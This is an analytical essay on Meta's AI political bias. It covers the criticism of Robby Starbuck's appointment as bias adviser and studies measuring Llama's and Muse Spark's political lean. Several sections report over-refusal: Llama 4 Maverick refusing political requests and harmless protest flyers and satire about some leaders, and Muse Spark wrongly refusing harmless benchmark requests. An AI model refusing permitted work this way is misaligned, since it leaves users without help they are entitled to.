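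GLAAD's own standard doesn't separate facts from values either. GLAAD argues that basic accuracy requires following medical consensus and international human rights standards, and that this has nothing to do with ideology. This is a good argument about medical evidence, but human rights standards are moral and legal commitments, and a person can reject one without making a factual error. Medical consensus can also be wrong. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and a model that merely deferred to the profession would have repeated this as fact. A model should therefore explain the evidence and its strength, as well as who endorses the conclusion.

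The July executive order unexpectedly supports part of GLAAD's objection. It directs agencies not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as PinkNews quotes it, and the answer about conversion therapy fails that standard. But the order also names "transgenderism" among the concepts it opposes, a word GLAAD rejects because it presents being transgender as an ideology. The two sides can therefore agree that accuracy comes first and still disagree about which statements are accurate.

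GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, wrote in the report that "neutrality is no longer an option", a line quoted in Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias*. In context, Ellis was asking developers to make their products safe on purpose instead of trusting whatever the training data produced, though a conservative might read the line as an admission that GLAAD wants a slanted model. Meta also believes that untreated training data produces a biased model, but it disagrees with GLAAD about the direction of the bias.

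### Reactions to Starbuck's appointment

Published criticism of Meta's decision to take Starbuck on as an adviser came largely from LGBTQ news outlets. GLAAD and the other members of Meta's civil rights advisory group do not appear to have issued their own statements about the decision.

The outlets focused on Starbuck's record. The Advocate's *Meta appoints anti-DEI and anti-LGBTQ+ conspiracy theorist Robby Starbuck* reported that he had co-produced a documentary claiming that toxic chemicals cause children to identify as LGBTQ. He had also suggested, without evidence, that a COVID-19 vaccine killed the actor Matthew Perry, whose death the autopsy attributed to ketamine. In 2024, before the appointment, the watchdog group Media Matters had compiled his statements in *Right-wing ex-director finds a business in boycotts*, including posts in which he blamed gay men's promiscuity for the AIDS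 crisis under President Reagan and warned of rapidly escalating "trans terrorism".

These statements are relevant to Starbuck's role because an adviser on bias helps decide which questions a model should treat as unsettled. If he asked for balance on whether chemicals make children gay, the result would be the kind of answer GLAAD warned about. There is no public evidence that he asked for anything like this.

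Media Matters acknowledged that Starbuck has said he doesn't hate gay people. He told CNN in 2024 that he wanted companies to take a "neutral" stance on social issues, and called his campaigns "corporate accountability for companies that depend on conservative consumers", according to Duffy. Of the advisory role, he told Fox Business that he wanted to protect Americans of every political stripe from ideological bias. Fox Business lists "anti-vaccine" among the false descriptions of him that Meta AI had generated. His remark about Perry doesn't by itself make that label accurate, since a person can blame one vaccine for one death without opposing vaccination in general. But it shows how a model could turn a real statement into a label that its subject rejects.

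GO Magazine's *Meta's New AI "Bias" Advisor Has A Long Anti-LGBTQ+ History* objected that "Starbuck is not an AI researcher". This hardly matters for part of the work. A conservative can notice dismissive wording or an omission that Meta's staff have missed in a model's answers without knowing how the model works. GLAAD itself asks AI companies to consult outside groups for their knowledge of a subject, and to pay them. Technical expertise matters more for working out whether an objectionable answer is typical, and whether a change in training has reduced the political lean or only moved it. It also matters for reducing hallucinations, the other part of Starbuck's role.

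The remaining objection is that Starbuck has no liberal counterpart. Meta's civil rights advisory group might have filled the role, and one of its members, GLAAD, had worked with the company since 2010, as Olson recalls in *This is Not Normal* (2025). But the group's task was to advise on how Meta's policies affected marginalised communities, and Meta had already bypassed it over the moderation rules. In 2026 Olson told Hendrix that GLAAD was having meetings about AI, but did not say that Meta was involved. The Democrats Meta hired that autumn do not fill the role either, because their job is to win over politicians and Meta has announced no role for them in training its models.

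## Evidence on Llama's political lean and the adviser's influence

In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Xi'an Jiaotong University compared how several language models responded to political prompts. Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers and ChatGPT the most left-leaning ones, as Axios recalled after the Llama 4 release. The result counts against Meta's claim that all leading models have historically leaned left, a tendency Meta called "well-known". The study does not show how Llama 3.3 or Llama 4 behaved, because neither existed in 2023.

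### Llama on political questionnaires

Later tests mostly support Meta's premise. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of open models, including small and large versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German tool that matches voters to parties. Each model answered yes, neutral or no, in German and in English. The researchers calculated how far each model agreed with each party, gave the parties imaginary seats in proportion, and averaged the seats' positions on a scale from −1 for Die Linke on the far left to +1 for the AfD on the far right.

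Every model leaned left, averaging 13.5% left of centre in German and 15% in English. For comparison, a model would score 16% left of centre if it agreed 70% with Die Linke, 65% with the Social Democrats and the Greens, 45% with the Christian Democrats and 35% with the AfD. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) averaged 9%, and the largest models averaged 22%. Llama 3 was about three points further left than Llama 2 at similar sizes.

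That gap between generations is small compared with the noise. Translating the statements into English moved the smallest Llama 2 by 6.8 points. The scale also follows the Bundestag's seating order, which puts the Greens at the exact centre, so a model that agreed with the Greens on every statement could score as moderate.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger American test. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a US voter and support or oppose 46 policies from a survey of 60,000 Americans. Their sample of 43 models included Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, and every model they scored this way fell on the Democratic side. Llama 4 Scout was among the most liberal on immigration. Rewording the prompt, or dropping the instruction to pretend, changed the answers only modestly.

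The models looked more moderate when the researchers asked them to vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress. They fell between the parties and sided with each about equally often. The researchers say this is because the text of a bill seldom makes its political direction obvious. A model may therefore recognise the liberal answer to a survey question about abortion but fail to tell from a spending bill's description which vote is liberal.

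### Questionnaires and ordinary requests

People rarely ask a chatbot to support or oppose a policy in one word. A forced choice can also exaggerate a slight preference. Aldahoul and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so a model that favoured "support" by 55 to 45 would say "support" on every try. If it leaned just as slightly toward the same political side on 20 questions, it would appear strongly partisan, although its longer answers might present both sides.

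Aldahoul and colleagues tested five newer models on real questions, using the opening questions from 1,019 political conversations that people had held with ChatGPT. Three other models rated the answers, but their ratings agreed only moderately. Depending on the model, 64% to 80% of answers were neutral, and the rest leaned liberal more often than conservative. The lean therefore also appeared outside the questionnaire, but it was weaker. None of the five models tested was a Llama model.

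The experiment helps interpret Meta's comparison between Llama 4 and Grok. Grok 4.1 Fast gave liberal answers 20% of the time and conservative answers 13% of the time, so its net lean was small even though it took a side in a third of its answers. If the earlier Grok that Meta used behaved similarly, matching its rate of strong political lean would be weak evidence that Llama 4 is neutral.

Starbuck feared that AI would unfairly influence elections. In a second experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 Americans discuss policies with chatbots for three minutes at a time. Llama 4 Scout was one of the liberal models used for immigration. Models not instructed to persuade had no detectable effect on people's views. When a system prompt instructed a model to argue one side, views shifted by about 10 percentage points more. On this evidence, a developer's deliberate instruction is a greater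 danger than a lean the model picked up by accident, at least in short conversations.

In some practical work, a model's political lean may also matter less than its lack of context. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models to write the official justification for 15 Romanian bills. Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.0 out of 5 for closeness to the real document, while the models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 4.6. All six did well on routine bills, such as those implementing EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for unusual ones. Lucau and Voicu concluded that missing context was the main risk to legislators, but they did not rate the answers on a left-right scale, so the answers could also have had a political lean.

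### Where the lean comes from

Meta attributed the left-leaning bias to the text available on the internet. Exler and colleagues also thought training data was the most likely source, but they did not test this. Testing it requires comparing a base model, which has only learned from text, with its post-trained version.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and two other models, from the Falcon and Qwen families. The Falcon and Qwen base models were near the political centre and moved sharply left in post-training. Llama's results were more mixed. On a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06, its base model already scored −1.73 on the 2022 survey questions, and post-training moved it only one point further left, so nearly two thirds of the final lean came from the pretraining text. On the 2024 questions, post-training moved Llama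 by 1.6 points and accounted for most of the final lean.

Meta's explanation is therefore incomplete. Internet text probably gave Llama 3.1 some of its lean, and Meta's own training added more. Nobody has published the same comparison for Llama 4.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, offers a reason why post-training would have this effect. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion. Hagendorff argues that these rules reflect concern for harm and fairness, the values liberals stress most, but leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives also value. Honesty also pushes models left, because an honest model follows scientific evidence, which the far right more often rejects on climate change and vaccines.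 Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that companies such as Meta undermine good training when they try to remove the lean.

Honesty can explain the lean on some questions. A model that gives accurate answers about the climate will contradict people who deny that it is warming, and obscuring those answers to look neutral would be false balance. But Aldahoul and colleagues found the lean concentrated in health care, government spending and welfare as well as climate. Honesty alone cannot explain why a model's answers would align with those of strong Democrats on questions that depend partly on values, such as how much a government should spend.

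The step about harm depends on whose idea of harm the developer adopts. Opponents of abortion believe it gravely harms a child, and supporters of stricter policing want to protect people from crime. A developer could train a model to avoid harm as either group understands it. Hagendorff acknowledges that a right-wing form of alignment might emphasise community and authority, but says developers do not currently consider these values. The lean therefore results from the values developers chose, which makes it hard to call inevitable.

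Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality and better public health. Even if their policies caused those outcomes, this would be an argument that left-wing policies reduce harm, but it would not show that training a chatbot to avoid insults makes it favour them.

Hagendorff names Anthropic among the companies whose models are not instructed to honour authority or tradition, which makes its model, Claude, a useful test case. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has trained Claude since early 2024 to discuss politics so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Two Claude models were among the three most conservative models tested on the American voter survey, though both still leaned slightly Democratic. This fits a weaker version of Hagendorff's claim, in which common training methods may push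 models to the left but a developer can choose how far they go.

### Whether Llama 4 became more balanced

Two independent groups tested Llama 4 on tasks closer to what Meta had promised. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) asked 27 models to write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. They used another model to rate how far each essay agreed with its proposition. They then told each model to write from eight extreme points of view, such as that of a right-wing authoritarian, and measured how much of the political map its essays covered.

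| Model | Economic position (negative is left) | Social position (negative is liberal) | Share of the map covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.6 | −4.6 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |

When assigned no role, Llama 4 leaned further left on economics than the older models, but it argued far more readily for views that differed from its default answers. Meta had promised less lean and a better account of each side, and these results support only the second promise. The three models also differ in size, which Exler and colleagues linked to lean, so the change may not come from Meta's training on political topics. The test did not include Llama 3.3, the model Meta used for comparison.

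In November 2025, Anthropic published the most direct test of even-handedness. It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. The requests included essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair passed if both sides got similar depth, engagement and evidence, and failed if, for example, one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

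Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%, the lowest of the six models. GPT-5 scored 89%, the two Claude models 94% and 95%, Grok 4 96%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. Maverick also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, even though Anthropic ran it with its system prompt and the system prompt Meta recommends tells the model not to refuse political prompts. Maverick acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, close to Grok 4's 34%.

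The 9% refusal rate is well above the rate of under 2% that Meta reported, but the rates are hard to compare because Meta did not publish its prompts. A 9% rate could also mean that Maverick refused only one side's prompt in as many as 18% of pairs. Anthropic did not report how often this happened or which side got the better answers. Its score shows that Maverick often treated the two sides differently, but Maverick could still have favoured each side equally often.

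Anthropic competes with Meta and used its own model, Claude, as the grader, so it repeated part of the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as a second grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, but they differed most over Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. Claude failed pairs of answers in which one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, or in which one side's case was clearly more persuasive. GPT-5 sometimes passed such pairs. Claude's standard seems better for a user who wants help with an essay, but Llama's exact score depends on the choice of standard.

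The conditions also favoured Claude. Anthropic used a system prompt to tell its own models to answer even-handedly, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Gemini still came first, so the prompt cannot explain the whole ranking.

Anthropic did not test Llama 3.3, so its results cannot show whether Llama 4 was an improvement. Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%, but Llama 3.3 might have scored 50% or 80%. Anyone could run the same test on both models, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions and the models are free to download.

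### Refusals to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, tested a different kind of political refusal in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) do not. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

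Llama 4 Maverick was the only Meta model in the test. It refused none of the requests about the five permissive places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, compared with averages of 14% and 34% across all ten models. Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the king of Cambodia, but wrote all five against President Erdoğan of Turkey. Restrictive laws therefore cannot fully explain its refusals. The refusals mentioned sensitivity, risk or illegality, but a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour.

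Maverick almost never refused to give an opinion. Whenever it answered a question about supporting a restrictive government, it advised against it, usually citing human rights. But it also tended to say there were no good reasons to protest against these governments. The Board found that models often cited the danger to protesters when discouraging protest.

The report has some errors. Its text says that Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but one of its tables gives the model a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The text and the table both give Maverick a refusal rate of zero for permissive places. Maverick's higher rate for restrictive places is also consistent with the detailed results on flyers, where it refused 16 of 25 requests about named leaders.

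Meta funds the Board through a trust that the company cannot control or revoke. The Board says that Meta had no part in the research and that the Board analysed Maverick the same way as the other models. The results give little reason to suspect favouritism, since the contrast between Maverick's two rates was among the sharpest in the study.

This is a separate question from left–right balance, since a model could treat American liberals and conservatives identically and still refuse to mock the Thai king. The study has only a little evidence on balance. Maverick wrote all five flyers requested against President Trump and all five against Gabriel Boric, then Chile's left-wing president, but the researchers measured only whether the model wrote them, not how good they were.

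### Political balance in the Muse models

Meta described Muse Spark as "at the frontier" in avoiding ideological bias. It also wrote in April 2026 that it had turned its guidelines on "handling different viewpoints" into clear, testable principles and had trained the model on the reasons behind its rules. It did not publish the principles on viewpoints or any results from testing them.

Three weeks later Meta released its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, whose scorecards compare the model with rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They cover dangerous capabilities, honesty, flattery and resistance to manipulation, but not political balance. The closest measure is the rate of false refusals. On one benchmark of harmless requests, Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and four times the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark is not about politics, so it does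 not show whether the refusals affect one political side more than the other.

Meta's current download page for Llama 4 lists scores for images, coding, reasoning and languages but none for political balance, although Meta promoted the model's political balance at its release.

### Starbuck's effect on Meta's products

The only public claim that Starbuck improved Meta's AI is in his joint statement with the company, which mentions "tremendous strides". As EDGE Media Network's *Meta Appoints Anti-DEI Figure Robby Starbuck as AI Bias Advisor* pointed out, the statement listed no technical measures. Meta had not described any change to its training data, safeguards or tests resulting from his role.

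Meta changed the chatbot's answers about Starbuck after he complained and before he became an adviser. Those changes concerned only him, so they are not evidence that he changed how the chatbot handles politics. Fox Business reported that his job was to bolster Meta's "existing efforts" against bias, so any improvement after August 2025 might have come from work already under way.

The independent tests of Llama 4 cannot show his influence as an adviser either, even if they were run after the settlement, because the model was released before it and downloaded copies do not change. His advice could have affected the Meta AI chatbot from August 2025, or Muse Spark, which came out eight months after the settlement.

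The best evidence of influence would be a dated recommendation from Starbuck, followed by a matching change in Meta's guidelines, training data or system prompt. Meta would also need to show Llama's results on the same prompts before and after the change.

Outsiders could try a weaker test if they had saved enough of Meta AI's answers from before August 2025. They could ask the same questions again and compare the change in its answers with the change in other chatbots' answers over the same period. If Meta AI and its rivals had become more balanced by the same amount, there would be little reason to credit Starbuck. Even if Meta AI had improved more, the cause would be unclear, because Meta also replaced the underlying model and faced pressure from the White House during those months.
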